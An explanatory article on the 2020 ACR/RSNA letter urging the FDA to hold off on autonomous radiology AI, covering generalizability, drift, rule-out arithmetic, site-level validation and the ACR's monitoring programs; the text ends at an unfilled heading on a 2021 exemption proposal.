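# The American College of Radiology and RSNA on autonomous radiology AI: the 2020 objection and the response

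## What did the ACR and RSNA tell the FDA in 2020?

On 30 June 2020, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) sent a joint letter to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medical devices may be sold. They asked the FDA not to authorize, for the time being, artificial intelligence (AI) that interprets medical images without a physician confirming the result. The ACR and RSNA are the two most prominent professional societies for radiologists in the United States. The ACR lobbies for the profession in Washington and writes practice standards, while the RSNA is chiefly a scientific society that publishes journals and holds a large annual meeting. In February 2026, the ACR reported a membership of more than 40,000 physicians, and the RSNA reported over 52,000 members in 150 countries.

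By then, radiologists had used image-analysis software for about two decades. The oldest products perform computer-aided detection (CADe), which marks places on an image that deserve a second look. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) characterizes a finding, for instance by estimating how likely a breast mass is to be malignant. Computer-aided triage (CADt) moves scans with suspected urgent findings, such as bleeding in the brain, up the radiologist's queue. With all three, a physician still reads the scan, and the software is usually called assistive. Autonomous AI, in the sense relevant to the letter, is software whose reading takes effect without a physician confirming it.

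American law treats these products as medical devices, which the FDA sorts into three classes by risk. A class III device needs premarket approval, so its maker must submit its own evidence that the device is safe and effective. Most class II devices need only 510(k) clearance, which the FDA grants when the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The new product must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. The legal standard for both routes is "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". Under FDA regulations, valid scientific evidence must show that a device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when used as intended, and that it will give clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population.

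Before 2020, the FDA had been moving radiology software toward lighter regulation. In its 2018 proposed order, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers*, it sought to reclassify CADe for certain breast, lung and dental images from class III to class II. The order described the role of these devices narrowly, as directing the clinician's attention to parts of an image while the clinician interprets it. According to HealthITAnalytics' *ACR, RSNA Caution FDA Against Autonomous AI in Medical Imaging*, the societies noted that no autonomous radiology algorithm had reached the US market by the time of their letter.

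### The February 2020 workshop

The letter responded to a public workshop that the FDA held on 25 and 26 February 2020 in Bethesda, Maryland. The FDA's announcement, *Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Radiological Imaging*, said that software could now perform some tasks on its own. It said the possibility of bypassing human review changed the balance of benefit and risk and raised the agency's expectations for safety and effectiveness. The FDA wanted the workshop to inform its thinking on regulation, according to Citeline's *FDA Holding February Public Meeting On Using AI In Radiology*. The agency accepted written comments until 30 June, the day the societies filed theirs.

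Several speakers discussed rule-out, in which software declares a scan normal, or free of one disease, so that no radiologist needs to read it. Joshua Schulman of MaxQ AI was on the program, and the company's talk was about ruling out time-sensitive, life-threatening conditions. De Feo and Imani (2020), in *Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Radiological Imaging*, a talk-by-talk record of the workshop, noted the benefits (speed, expert-level performance and greater clinical confidence) and the difficulties (low prevalence, high risk and significant error rates). Peter Chang of the University of California, Irvine, co-founder of Avicenna.ai, explained the commercial appeal in a talk covered by AuntMinnie's *What issues are hindering AI's utility in radiology?*. If software can clear some scans with enough confidence, radiologists save all the time they would have spent reading them.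 Chang said developers were studying the idea most heavily for head CT without contrast and for chest CT screening.

Radiologists at the workshop were warier. According to De Feo and Imani, Constance Lehman, then chief of breast imaging at Massachusetts General Hospital, named three risks. Performance in a virtual test may not carry over to the clinic, the software may miss cancers that a human reader would have caught, and clinics may use an excellent tool on patients or for purposes it was not designed for.

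Something similar had already happened in mammography. Lee et al. (2020) wrote in *The Breast* that clinics rapidly adopted CAD around 2000 without robust observational studies or randomized trials to suggest that it improved screening across a population. The evidence behind FDA approval came from small reader studies, in which a group of radiologists interprets a test set of images. In a Massachusetts General Hospital press release that August (2020), Lehman said that the early studies were encouraging but that better outcomes for patients never appeared.

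Laura Coombs of the ACR's data science staff and Keith Dreyer of the ACR Data Science Institute also gave a talk for the ACR. According to De Feo and Imani's record, they said that rule-out tools need an extremely high negative predictive value (the share of scans called normal that really are normal), different tests from other CAD products, and continued checks for false negatives after release.

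Some arithmetic shows why the talk went beyond a demand for a high predictive value. If *p* is the prevalence of the disease, then

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − *p*) / [specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*]

where sensitivity is the share of abnormal scans that the tool flags and specificity the share of normal scans that it correctly calls normal. Suppose that 50 women in 10,000 have breast cancer at screening, and that a tool has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It clears 7,960 healthy women and 10 women with cancer. Its negative predictive value is 99.9%, although it has missed one cancer in five. With a rare disease the figure looks superb for almost any tool, so a regulator has to look at sensitivity separately and count the misses.

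Low prevalence also means that a larger share of alarms are false. Chang gave the example of a disease present in 10% of cases, where a tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a positive predictive value of only 31%. Raising both to 90% brings it to 50%, so half of all alarms are still false.

In their letter, the societies objected to software that interprets images without a physician confirming the interpretation. Their examples, according to Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, were algorithms that identify normal examinations or rule out critical diseases. This category is much narrower than the scope of the first day, which De Feo and Imani recorded as software that uses AI "to automate some portion of the radiological imaging workflow". That definition includes triage software, which reorders a worklist. Triage software was already on sale, and nobody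 in the dispute proposed to ban it. On the second day, Anthony Samir, who heads a body ultrasound service, pointed out that a human cannot practically take part in some tasks, such as image reconstruction.

### The letter's arguments

Howard Fleishon, chair of the ACR, and Bruce Haffty, chair of the RSNA, signed the letter, which ran to six pages according to Radiology Business. They argued that the FDA did not yet have a way to give the "reasonable assurance" that the law requires, so it was premature to consider approval or clearance. They did not argue that autonomous reading could never work. Their position leaves the burden of proof with developers, where device law already puts it.

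The ACR and RSNA began with generalizability, meaning how well an algorithm keeps its accuracy on patients, scanners and protocols other than those it was developed with. They wrote that no comprehensive, research-based criteria existed for ensuring it, and that a considerable body of published research suggested that algorithms often performed poorly across varied patient populations. The letter's other evidence was a survey of ACR members. *Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2020) reports that only 30% of radiologists used AI in clinical practice, with an average of 1.2 algorithms each. Among users, 93% called the results inconsistent and 95% would not use the algorithms without a physician also reading the scan.

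The last two figures are weaker evidence than the published studies because they measure opinion, and "inconsistent" could cover anything from a dangerous miss to a nuisance alarm. The respondents were also describing assistive products, whose makers never claimed that anyone could use them without a physician. A radiologist who refuses to rely on a triage tool alone is using it correctly. The survey does show that in 2020 few radiologists had much experience that could support a case for autonomy.

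Chang, who had his own company in this market, gave more technical reasons why a hospital's results may differ from a vendor's figures. He said vendors may test on clean, curated images, whereas real scans include patients who moved and examinations that technologists performed without the intended contrast agent. Data can also leak between training and test sets. A developer may train on 10,000 or even 100,000 patients but test on a couple of hundred, and may offer the product for all scanners after training on data from only some of them.

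The societies' next concern was that hospitals use scanners from different manufacturers with different protocols, and that both change quickly. An algorithm that works when it is installed can therefore lose accuracy later, an effect known as drift. Fleishon and Haffty, as quoted by Ridley, saw no "definable mechanism to ensure the longitudinal performance of the algorithm". With assistive software, the radiologist provides an informal mechanism, because someone who reads every scan will eventually notice that the software's marks have stopped making sense. With rule-out software, no radiologist reads the scans that the software clears, so its misses could go unnoticed.

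At least one developer shared this worry. A workshop talk on surveillance after sale followed the ACR's, in the slot the agenda gives to Robert Lindsey of Imagen Technologies. The speaker said that testing before sale could not by itself ensure safety and efficacy.

In the letter's most demanding argument, Fleishon and Haffty wrote that if the aim is to remove the physician, the public must know that the algorithm will be "as safe and effective as the physicians it replaces", including in its use of context and its detection of secondary findings. Radiology Business quoted them as saying that this level of safety was "a long way off". For example, software that correctly finds no bleeding on a head CT does not rule out a tumor or a skull fracture, which a radiologist looking for bleeding would ordinarily see as well.

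This is a demanding standard, and perhaps an unfair one for a tool that makes a single narrow claim. It is hardest to meet when an examination is open-ended. Screening mammography comes much closer to asking a single question, so the argument from secondary findings is weaker there, though a reader still benefits from earlier images and the patient's history. The societies made no exception for it. According to Diagnostic Imaging, they were "not confident" that screening mammograms could safely go without a radiologist's interpretation.

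A related problem, Chang said, is that neural networks work most of the time but occasionally make an error that a first- or second-year resident would not. Comparisons of average accuracy tend to miss this, because a tool could match radiologists' overall error rate and still fail on cases that any trainee would have caught. Chang thought such errors would be very hard to defend when it came to liability. He left open whether an autonomous reader would have to equal an expert or surpass one.

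### Locked and continuously learning algorithms

The societies treated continuously learning algorithms, which keep adjusting themselves using data they process in use, as a special problem. A locked algorithm always produces the same output for the same image until the maker issues a new version. The FDA had published a discussion paper on the subject in 2019. Zagoudis (2019) described a total product life cycle approach in which the agency would assess a company's quality culture as well as its product, and would authorize a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) listing the modifications the maker expected to make.

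Slides by an FDA official (Petrick, 2019) divided such a plan into two parts. The "pre-specifications" state what kinds of change the maker intends, within a defined range around the original device. The "algorithm change protocol" states, step by step, how the maker will carry out and validate each change.

Fleishon and Haffty doubted that this would be enough without a physician. Oakes (2020), in *Radiologists to FDA*, quoted their view that, without expert oversight of each use and real-time monitoring of products in service, "it may be infeasible" for the FDA to ensure the safety of continuously adaptive algorithms. Their concern is reasonable, because a test result applies only to the version tested, and an algorithm that changes every week is soon a different version. Adaptive software also needs correct answers to learn from, and in radiology these often come from the physician's reading.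 Without the physician, the algorithm must wait for biopsies and later diagnoses, or learn from its own output and risk reinforcing its mistakes.

But this argument does not apply to a locked rule-out tool, so it cannot support a halt to autonomous AI in general. In 2025 comments on FDA draft guidance, the ACR was still asking the agency to address both autonomous AI and adaptive systems. Radiology Business' *Monitoring, reimbursement and transparency* reports that the ACR later made a similar request about continuously learning systems in a letter to the White House.

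### What the societies asked for

Most of the requests covered every radiology algorithm, assistive ones included. As HealthITAnalytics, Diagnostic Imaging and Oakes reported them, Fleishon and Haffty wanted the FDA to:

- require testing on varied data from several sites, to ensure a minimum level of generalizability across patients, equipment and imaging protocols;
- make developers state on the label which equipment and protocols the product supports, and advise users to keep to those that the validation covered;
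- require continuous monitoring after sale, with data on patient demographics, equipment and protocols, possibly through trusted third-party registries;
- work closely with radiology organizations to find practical uses for autonomous AI;
- hold off on any pathway for autonomous AI until assistive algorithms were in wider use and their safety and efficacy under supervision were on record.

The testing and labeling requests are connected, because a hospital can learn little from a test at five others unless the label names the scanners they used. But if such a label were applied strictly, it would soon be out of date, because a hospital that replaced its scanner or changed its protocol would no longer match the validated conditions.

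The societies wanted interpreting physicians to monitor the algorithms, but an autonomous tool has no interpreting physician, a problem they seem not to have resolved. A hospital would have to create the role, for example by having radiologists re-read a random sample of the scans that the software had cleared. That is feasible, but it would use some of the labor that rule-out is meant to save.

The passage that HealthITAnalytics quotes doesn't give a date, level of adoption or error rate at which the delay would end, so a developer could not have learned from it how much evidence would satisfy the societies.

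### The exception for undiagnosed chronic disease

The societies were open to some uses of autonomous AI. They recommended that the FDA focus on software that detects and measures chronic disease on scans taken for other reasons, and called this "an excellent way to begin bringing autonomous AI into radiological care". Ridley listed their examples: emphysema, hepatic steatosis (fatty liver), high body mass index and osteoporosis in patients scanned for an injury or inflammatory disease. Radiologists often see these conditions already, but the finding is buried in a report about something else and never reaches the problem list in the patient's record, so nobody follows it up. Software could measure the condition and send the result straight to the patient's care team through the electronic record.

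There is a good case that this is consistent with the rest of the letter. A radiologist still reads the trauma scan for the trauma, so if the software misses a thinning spine, the patient is no worse off than without it. But if a rule-out tool misses a bleed, the patient has lost the reading that would have found it. On this view, the societies cared most about whether software adds a reading or removes one, and "autonomous" was a slightly misleading name for that distinction.

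Their stated reasons do not support this distinction, however, because poor generalizability, varied scanners and drift affect a bone-density algorithm as much as a bleed detector. Measurements of emphysema on CT, for example, change with slice thickness and image reconstruction method. Using Chang's figures, with a disease present in one patient in ten and 90% sensitivity and specificity, half of the positive results entering patients' records would be wrong. Each could lead to further tests or a mistaken diagnosis that stays with the patient for years. If the FDA could not give reasonable assurance about autonomous algorithms in general, it could not do so for these tools without evidence specific to them.

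Fleishon and Haffty weaken their case by likening these uses to the autonomous detection of diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes, for which the FDA had authorized a device from the company IDx in 2018. That device is used in primary care, and patients with a negative result go home without an eye specialist looking at their images. This makes it closer to the rule-out tools that the societies opposed than to an extra measurement on a trauma scan. The exception makes sense as a judgment about which mistakes do less harm, but it does not follow from the letter's argument about what the FDA can and cannot assure.

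### Whether supervised use can show that unsupervised use is safe

The request to wait assumed that the FDA would learn what it needed to know about autonomous AI from experience with assistive AI. This is clearly right in one respect. A good rule-out tool rarely misses an abnormal scan, so measuring its miss rate takes a large number of scans. Showing with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than one abnormal scan per 1,000 it clears requires re-reading about 3,000 cleared scans and finding no misses. Each scanner type or patient group that has to be assessed separately needs about 3,000 of its own. Supervised use provides these readings with little extra work, because a radiologist is looking at every scan anyway.

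The data are useful only if hospitals store the software's result before the radiologist sees it. Otherwise, the radiologist's reading is no longer an independent check. Hospitals also need later information, such as biopsies and subsequent cancers, because a lesion that both the software and the radiologist miss will otherwise count as agreement that the scan was normal. The supervised product must also resemble the one that would run alone. A triage tool that puts suspicious scans first can leave some abnormal ones in their usual place in the queue, because a radiologist will read them later that day. A rule-out tool needs a much more cautious threshold, so a regulator can learn little about it from a triage tool's record unless the hospital has kept the underlying scores.

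Ordinary records of assisted reading meet few of these conditions. They measure the radiologist and the software together, which can reveal little about either, as the history of CAD shows. Lehman noted in the Massachusetts General Hospital release that readers respond to CAD in different ways and may do the same with AI. The combined results may look similar whether a cautious reader is correcting a poor algorithm or a careless reader is misusing a good one. Wider adoption is the easiest part of the request to observe, but it would not have distinguished these cases on its own.

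Even a well-kept record doesn't show what happens once the radiologist has gone. Somebody must still reject blurred scans and notice when a scan shows the wrong body part, and Chang argued that final performance depends on all of these steps in the imaging pipeline together. In August 2020, Lehman recommended careful testing in prospective clinical trials, which can directly compare patients' outcomes with and without a radiologist.

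## Why might an algorithm fail at a new hospital, and how can a hospital check?

A radiology algorithm learns from images that people or other software have labeled as showing a disease or not. The developer adjusts it until its output predicts those labels well. The algorithm can use features that a radiologist wouldn't consider medically relevant. If images from another hospital differ in the features it relies on, its accuracy can fall.

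### How accuracy is lost

The most obvious difference between hospitals is their equipment. A small lung nodule looks fainter in a thick CT slice than in a thin one because the scanner averages it with the surrounding lung. Software trained on thin slices may therefore miss it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a way to test lung-nodule software against systematic changes in CT settings. It cites outside evaluations of radiology algorithms in which performance fell by as much as 24%.

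Patients also differ between hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, describes a fracture classifier whose specificity fell sharply when researchers moved it from younger trauma patients to an older group. Andrew Voter and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined Aidoc software that detects bleeding in the brain. According to Health Imaging's *Algorithm's 'unexpected' weakness raises larger concerns about AI's potential in broader populations*, they found that the software was less sensitive than in earlier studies and performed worse in patients who had previously had neurosurgery.

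Even if an algorithm's sensitivity and specificity stay the same at a new hospital, a smaller share of its alarms will be correct if the disease is rarer there. If both measures are 90%, half of the alarms are correct when one patient in ten has the disease, but only about 8% are correct when one in a hundred does.

Shortcuts are harder to spot. These are features that predict the label in the training data but aren't signs of disease. Patients too ill to stand often have their chest X-rays taken in bed, with the beam passing from front to back, while healthier patients stand and the beam passes the other way. An algorithm can learn to treat the bedside view as evidence of pneumonia. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained to ignore the view. It did better on another hospital's images than a standard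 model.

The same differences can arise within one hospital over time and cause drift. In *Current clinical applications of AI in Radiology and their best supporting evidence* (2020), Tariq, Purkayastha and colleagues pointed out that people adapt to such changes, while a maker cannot significantly adjust an FDA-authorized model without losing its authorization. Some failures happen before the algorithm reads an image. In comments to the FDA in December 2025, the ACR warned that scanners, protocols and examination names change constantly, and that hospitals have to watch for scans that never reach the right algorithm.

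### The evidence available in 2020

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured the problem using 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient network in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested them on new images. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen abnormal scan a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

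| Training data | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at the NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The model trained on both hospitals had the highest score, 0.931 on the combined test set, but most of its apparent advantage came from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image scored 0.861 on the same set. Within each hospital, the joint model scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as the models trained on one hospital alone. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was correct for more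 than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images, and its clues included the letters that mark left and right.

To check this explanation, they built training sets in which only the prevalence differed. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When the rates differed about tenfold, its score rose on the combined test set but not in Indiana.

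The societies asked for multi-site testing, but testing at several hospitals can make an algorithm look better than it is if the developer trained it on data from the same hospitals and reports one pooled figure. A useful test uses hospitals that contributed no training data and reports a separate result for each.

The study's Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the declines there for the two single-hospital models were not statistically significant. Curators labeled the Indiana reports, while software labeled nearly all of the others, so some of the decline may reflect disagreement about what counts as pneumonia.

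Rule-out may be harder at a new hospital than the AUCs suggest. Zech and colleagues chose a new threshold for each test set to reach 95% sensitivity, whereas a product normally arrives with its threshold already set. They also found that the same score could imply very different probabilities of pneumonia at different hospitals. A model can rank patients reasonably well at a new hospital and still clear far too many sick ones because its threshold is wrong for that hospital.

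*Design Characteristics of Studies Reporting the Performance of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2019) reviewed 516 studies of medical-imaging AI published between January and mid-August 2018 and found that only 31, or 6%, had tested an algorithm on outside data. None of the 31 combined data from several institutions with prospective collection and a cohort design, in which researchers test patients as they arrive instead of assembling separate groups of sick and healthy people. The other 94% of studies don't show whether their algorithms would work or fail at a new hospital.

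The evidence for commercial products was uneven. Tariq and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the makers of 45 FDA-authorized tools and obtained information on fewer than half of the tools. Aidoc had tested its brain-bleed software on 7,112 head CTs from two centers, but it had tested its cervical spine fracture software on 186 cases from three sites, an average of 62 per site.

The societies' letter cited an opinion survey that the ACR's Data Science Institute ran online from 13 April to 20 May 2020. Only 493 of the 1,861 respondents used AI, according to Ridley's *What's keeping radiologists from adopting AI?*. Most of these users were satisfied with AI overall, although 95% would not trust it to run autonomously. The researchers suspected that many respondents had counted older mammography CAD as AI, so some of the distrust may concern that older software.

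### Whether the problem has shrunk

Researchers now test on outside data more often. *Artificial intelligence in spine care*, a 2026 review, found external validation in 53% of the studies it covered. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, also from 2026, found it in 8 of 13. It is less common in fracture research, where *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* found it in 11 of 40 studies. Prospective testing remains rare, with one study each in the tomosynthesis and fracture reviews. All three reviews cover narrower fields than the 2019 review and selected studies differently, so the rise from 6% is only a rough guide.

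The 2025 systematic review found that all six models it examined did somewhat worse on outside data. AUC and accuracy usually fell only slightly, and the largest drops were often in specificity. For a rule-out tool, lower specificity mainly means clearing fewer normal scans, which costs money but is less dangerous than a loss of sensitivity.

Some newer models have performed nearly as well on images from new sources. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compared five versions of a chest X-ray classifier, some built on DINOv3, a general-purpose image model from Meta. The researchers trained them on more than 150,000 images from one collection and tested them on two others. The AUC fell by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 to 11.6 points in Zech and colleagues' study. The two studies are only loosely comparable because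 the newer one covered seven labels and the older one only pneumonia.

An algorithm can also perform well on average but poorly on a particular condition. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, a 2026 trial protocol from Brazil, reports an external test on 1,092 chest X-rays. The software found every pneumothorax (air around the lung) but only 55% of cases of atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). The protocol notes a gap between internal and external performance.

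The problem has probably shrunk for the best new models on common chest findings, but it remains. These studies also provide little evidence on whether a fixed threshold keeps its sensitivity at a new hospital, which matters most when no radiologist reads the scan.

### What a small loss of sensitivity costs

Suppose a hospital uses a rule-out tool on 10,000 scans, of which 1,000 are abnormal. The tool has a specificity of 40%, so it correctly clears 3,600 of the 9,000 normal scans, and no radiologist reads them. It also clears 10 abnormal scans if its sensitivity is 99%, but 50 if its sensitivity at this hospital is really 95%.

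A decline of four percentage points multiplies the number of missed patients by five. The tool clears 3,650 scans instead of 3,610, so a manager watching the workload would see the share of scans cleared rise only from 36.1% to 36.5%. The share of cleared scans that are normal falls from 99.7% to 98.6%, which still sounds excellent. The hospital can find the extra 40 patients only by checking for missed cases.

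### How many scans a local test needs

A tool's miss rate, *m*, is the share of abnormal scans it wrongly clears, or one minus its sensitivity. The probability that it catches all of *n* abnormal scans is (1 − *m*)^*n*. If a hospital sees no misses in *n* abnormal scans, it can be 95% confident that *m* is below a limit *L* when (1 − *L*)^*n* is at most 5%. For small limits, this takes about 3/*L* abnormal scans.

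| Miss rate to exclude | Abnormal scans needed, with no misses | Total scans at 10% prevalence | Total scans at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 | 600 | 6,000 |
| 2% | about 150 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| 1% | about 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |

If a disease appears in one scan in a hundred, a department that performs 50 relevant scans a day would need 300 working days to collect 15,000 scans, about 150 of which would show the disease.

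These are minimums, and a good tool will often fail such a test. Software with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of catching all 150 abnormal scans. If the hospital collected 1,000 abnormal scans instead, it could allow 12 misses and still conclude that the miss rate was below 2%, and the same tool would pass about four times in five. Finding 1,000 abnormal scans would take about 10,000 scans if 10% are abnormal and 100,000 if 1% are.

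A hospital can save effort by testing the software on 150 known abnormal scans from its archive. But it finds those scans through old reports, so the test leaves out abnormalities that radiologists missed, and a hurried search may favor obvious cases. Both problems tend to make the software look more accurate than it is.

### Checking an algorithm step by step

In 2020, the societies asked for multi-site testing and monitoring, which were mainly duties for developers and the FDA. The ACR later stressed site-level validation, which adds a task for the hospital. In January 2025, it asked the FDA to explore site-specific validation requirements for devices built on generative AI. It also suggested that makers of these devices could test the software alone, without studying how radiologists perform with it, if hospitals then validated and monitored it locally. Hospitals would then produce, after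 the sale, some of the evidence that developers would otherwise produce before it.

The ACR's comments of December 2025 and the practice parameter that the ACR wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) describe the process in some detail. Combined, they amount to roughly this:

1. A governance group that includes at least one physician qualified to read the images selects the tool. It checks the maker's instructions for use, which describe the intended use and the tests behind FDA clearance.
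2. Before any testing, the group agrees on what performance it will accept, with separate figures for relevant patient groups and types of examination.
3. Staff run the software on local scans with known answers, in a "sandbox" cut off from the systems used for patient care.
4. If it passes, a few radiologists use it on day-to-day patients.
5. The hospital releases it to everyone and keeps monitoring agreement with radiologists, errors by patient group, delays and failures to produce a result.
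6. New software versions, scanners, protocols or patient populations trigger a retest. If performance drops, the hospital notifies the vendor, audits cases, and may return to an earlier version or suspend the tool.

The ACR said some institutions spend three to six months on the sandbox test, the limited trial and the move to full use. Neither document gives a number for acceptable performance, so two hospitals could follow every step and accept very different miss rates. The limited trial of a rule-out tool would also have to run in the background while radiologists read every scan.

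The hardest part of monitoring is knowing the right answer. Many hospitals compare the software's output with the radiologist's report, which is cheap, but the report may not be independent of the software. For example, *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a 2026 evaluation at Mass General Brigham, used radiologists' reports on 650 consecutive CT scans, and the radiologists could see the AI's results when they wrote them.

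Automating the comparison introduces further errors. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, 2025) used nine language-model agents to analyze 29,766 head CT reports to check a triage tool for brain bleeds. The best models reached an AUC of 0.78, which is too low for a hospital to rely on without people reviewing disputed cases.

Hospitals can also monitor an algorithm for change without knowing the correct reading of each image. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study at two trusts in Britain's National Health Service, tracked the X-rays fed to two AI applications and the scores they produced. The scores were mostly stable, and the unusual images mainly had quality problems that staff could fix. Such monitoring is useful for detecting the effects of a new scanner or a faulty protocol, but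 an algorithm can produce stable scores even if it was inaccurate from the start.

### The ACR's programs

The ACR has created several programs for these tasks. In June 2024 it launched the ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI (ARCH-AI), which recognizes facilities for how they manage AI. AuntMinnie's *ACR launches AI quality assurance program for radiology facilities* lists an interdisciplinary governance group and an inventory of algorithms among the criteria. The ACR says facilities attest to their own compliance, so recognition is weaker evidence than an outside inspection.

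Assess-AI, a national registry that the ACR launched on 18 November 2024, monitors how algorithms perform. A hospital submits the software's results, scan metadata, patient demographics and the text of the radiology report, with identifying details removed. A language model extracts the radiologist's finding from the report, and the registry calculates how often it agrees with the software's result. Hospitals can see results for each algorithm and compare themselves with similar facilities. The ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide* says the results are updated monthly. By spring 2026, the ACR listed 12 uses, including brain bleeds, pulmonary embolism and breast density.

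The registry can therefore help a hospital whose radiologists read every scan. It cannot find a rule-out tool's misses, because a scan that nobody reads has no radiologist's report for comparison. In its December 2025 comments, the ACR also says that radiologists cannot readily verify many measurements and risk scores in daily practice, so the available methods do not monitor them well. This is a problem for the exception in the 2020 letter, which covered measurements of this kind.

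The ACR's Council approved the practice parameter at its annual meeting in spring 2026. It is guidance, and its preamble says it should not serve as a legal standard of care. It recommends that only clinicians who can interpret the images without the software should use imaging AI, and advises against communicating AI results unless such a clinician has incorporated them into the normal report. These recommendations exclude rule-out and seem stricter than the 2020 exception, which allowed software to send a measurement straight to the patient's care team.

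On 1 December 2026, the ACR launched an accreditation program for facilities that use AI. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that the program will begin with 10 pilot sites in early 2027 and assess governance, security, technical integration, local testing, training and monitoring. In 2025, the college planned to use peer reviewers and to retire ARCH-AI once accreditation was in place, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*.

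There is little basis yet for saying whether the ACR's programs make patients safer. The ACR told the FDA that 2,321 facilities were using ACR Connect, the software through which hospitals can join Assess-AI, but the software also serves other registries and research, so the number using Assess-AI may be much smaller. The ACR's comments and announcements report no algorithm failure rates from Assess-AI and no evidence that ARCH-AI sites detect problems sooner than other hospitals. The accreditation pilots have not yet started.

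### Who can afford to check

Small practices may lack the money and staff to validate algorithms locally. In 2021, the ACR told the FDA that most facilities did not have the resources to test tools for each possible use, according to Health Imaging's *ACR wants the FDA to enhance artificial intelligence device transparency*. The ACR concluded that makers should publish their test data, perhaps in a summary like a food label. If its assessment is right, most facilities would need someone else to do much of the work of local validation.

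Even well-resourced hospitals are still learning how to monitor AI. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) described monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, where a dedicated team had put 17 of its own algorithms into use since 2019. They noted that they could find few practical reports on the subject. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study from 2025, found that ten participants did no monitoring, largely because their projects were at an early stage. It recommended regional networks to support small hospitals.

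Sharing the work is the best answer to the cost objection. Twenty small practices with the same scanner and protocol could together collect 150 abnormal scans much faster than any one of them could alone. They would still have to check that each practice's images reached the software correctly and that no practice's results were much worse than the pooled result. A registry such as Assess-AI is a sensible place to do this for supervised tools.

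But the ACR also has an interest in the outcome. It writes the standard and runs the registry and the accreditation program, and in July 2026 it was promoting an "array of products and services" for AI to hospitals in the US and abroad. In December 2025 it asked the FDA to count participation in registries, naming its own as an example, toward the monitoring that manufacturers must do after sale. According to the ACR, a petition to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review would require a monitoring plan for each exempted device. That requirement could bring such registries more business.

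The case for local checks rests on studies by people with no stake in the ACR's programs and on arithmetic that anyone can repeat, so the ACR's own stake does not undermine it. That stake is a reason for the FDA to judge any registry by published criteria, such as whether it detects known failures, and to accept competing registries that meet them.

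## How did American developers and the FDA respond?

In June 2020, the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance (MITA), a trade group for makers of imaging equipment, sent the FDA comments on the February workshop. MITA (2020) urged the agency to adopt a framework for analyzing risk and suggested questions that reviewers could ask about each product, from the purpose of its output to how its maker would update the algorithm. It also wanted international consensus standards for data quality. It asked for flexibility in how data are collected after sale, because the best method depends on the device and the kind of data it produces.

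MITA was almost certainly not replying to the ACR and RSNA, since they filed their letter on the last day for comments. Both sides wanted data collected after products went on sale. But MITA expected its framework to bring new products to market sooner, while the societies wanted the FDA to hold back most autonomous AI. If the FDA judged each product by its own risks, it could authorize a low-risk autonomous tool without waiting for assistive AI to become common.

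Developers could also point to IDx-DR, the autonomous test for diabetic retinopathy that the societies had mentioned in their letter, as a precedent outside radiology. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for one disease and informs one decision, whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. Reading a whole scan also means looking for secondary findings. IDx-DR shows that the FDA would accept a diagnosis without a physician when the question was narrow enough, but it provides little evidence about software that declares a whole scan normal.

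According to Orenstein's *Who's Minding the AI?*, Bibb Allen of the ACR Data Science Institute saw no patient safety risk in IDx-DR because an ophthalmologist examines the patients whom the clinic refers and checks the software's result. That check catches false alarms but not misses, because the clinic doesn't refer patients whose disease the software misses. Allen's example of the danger in radiology was a brain bleed that the software misses and a radiologist would have caught. Missed retinopathy is the same kind of error, though it usually causes harm more slowly.

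David Vidal, a lawyer who worked at IDx before joining the Mayo Clinic, told Orenstein that the FDA typically looks for tests at three or more independent sites with varied patients. That is close to the multi-site testing the societies had requested. Allen complained that the FDA did not make developers disclose how many sites or which scanners they had used.

### The 2021 exemption proposal

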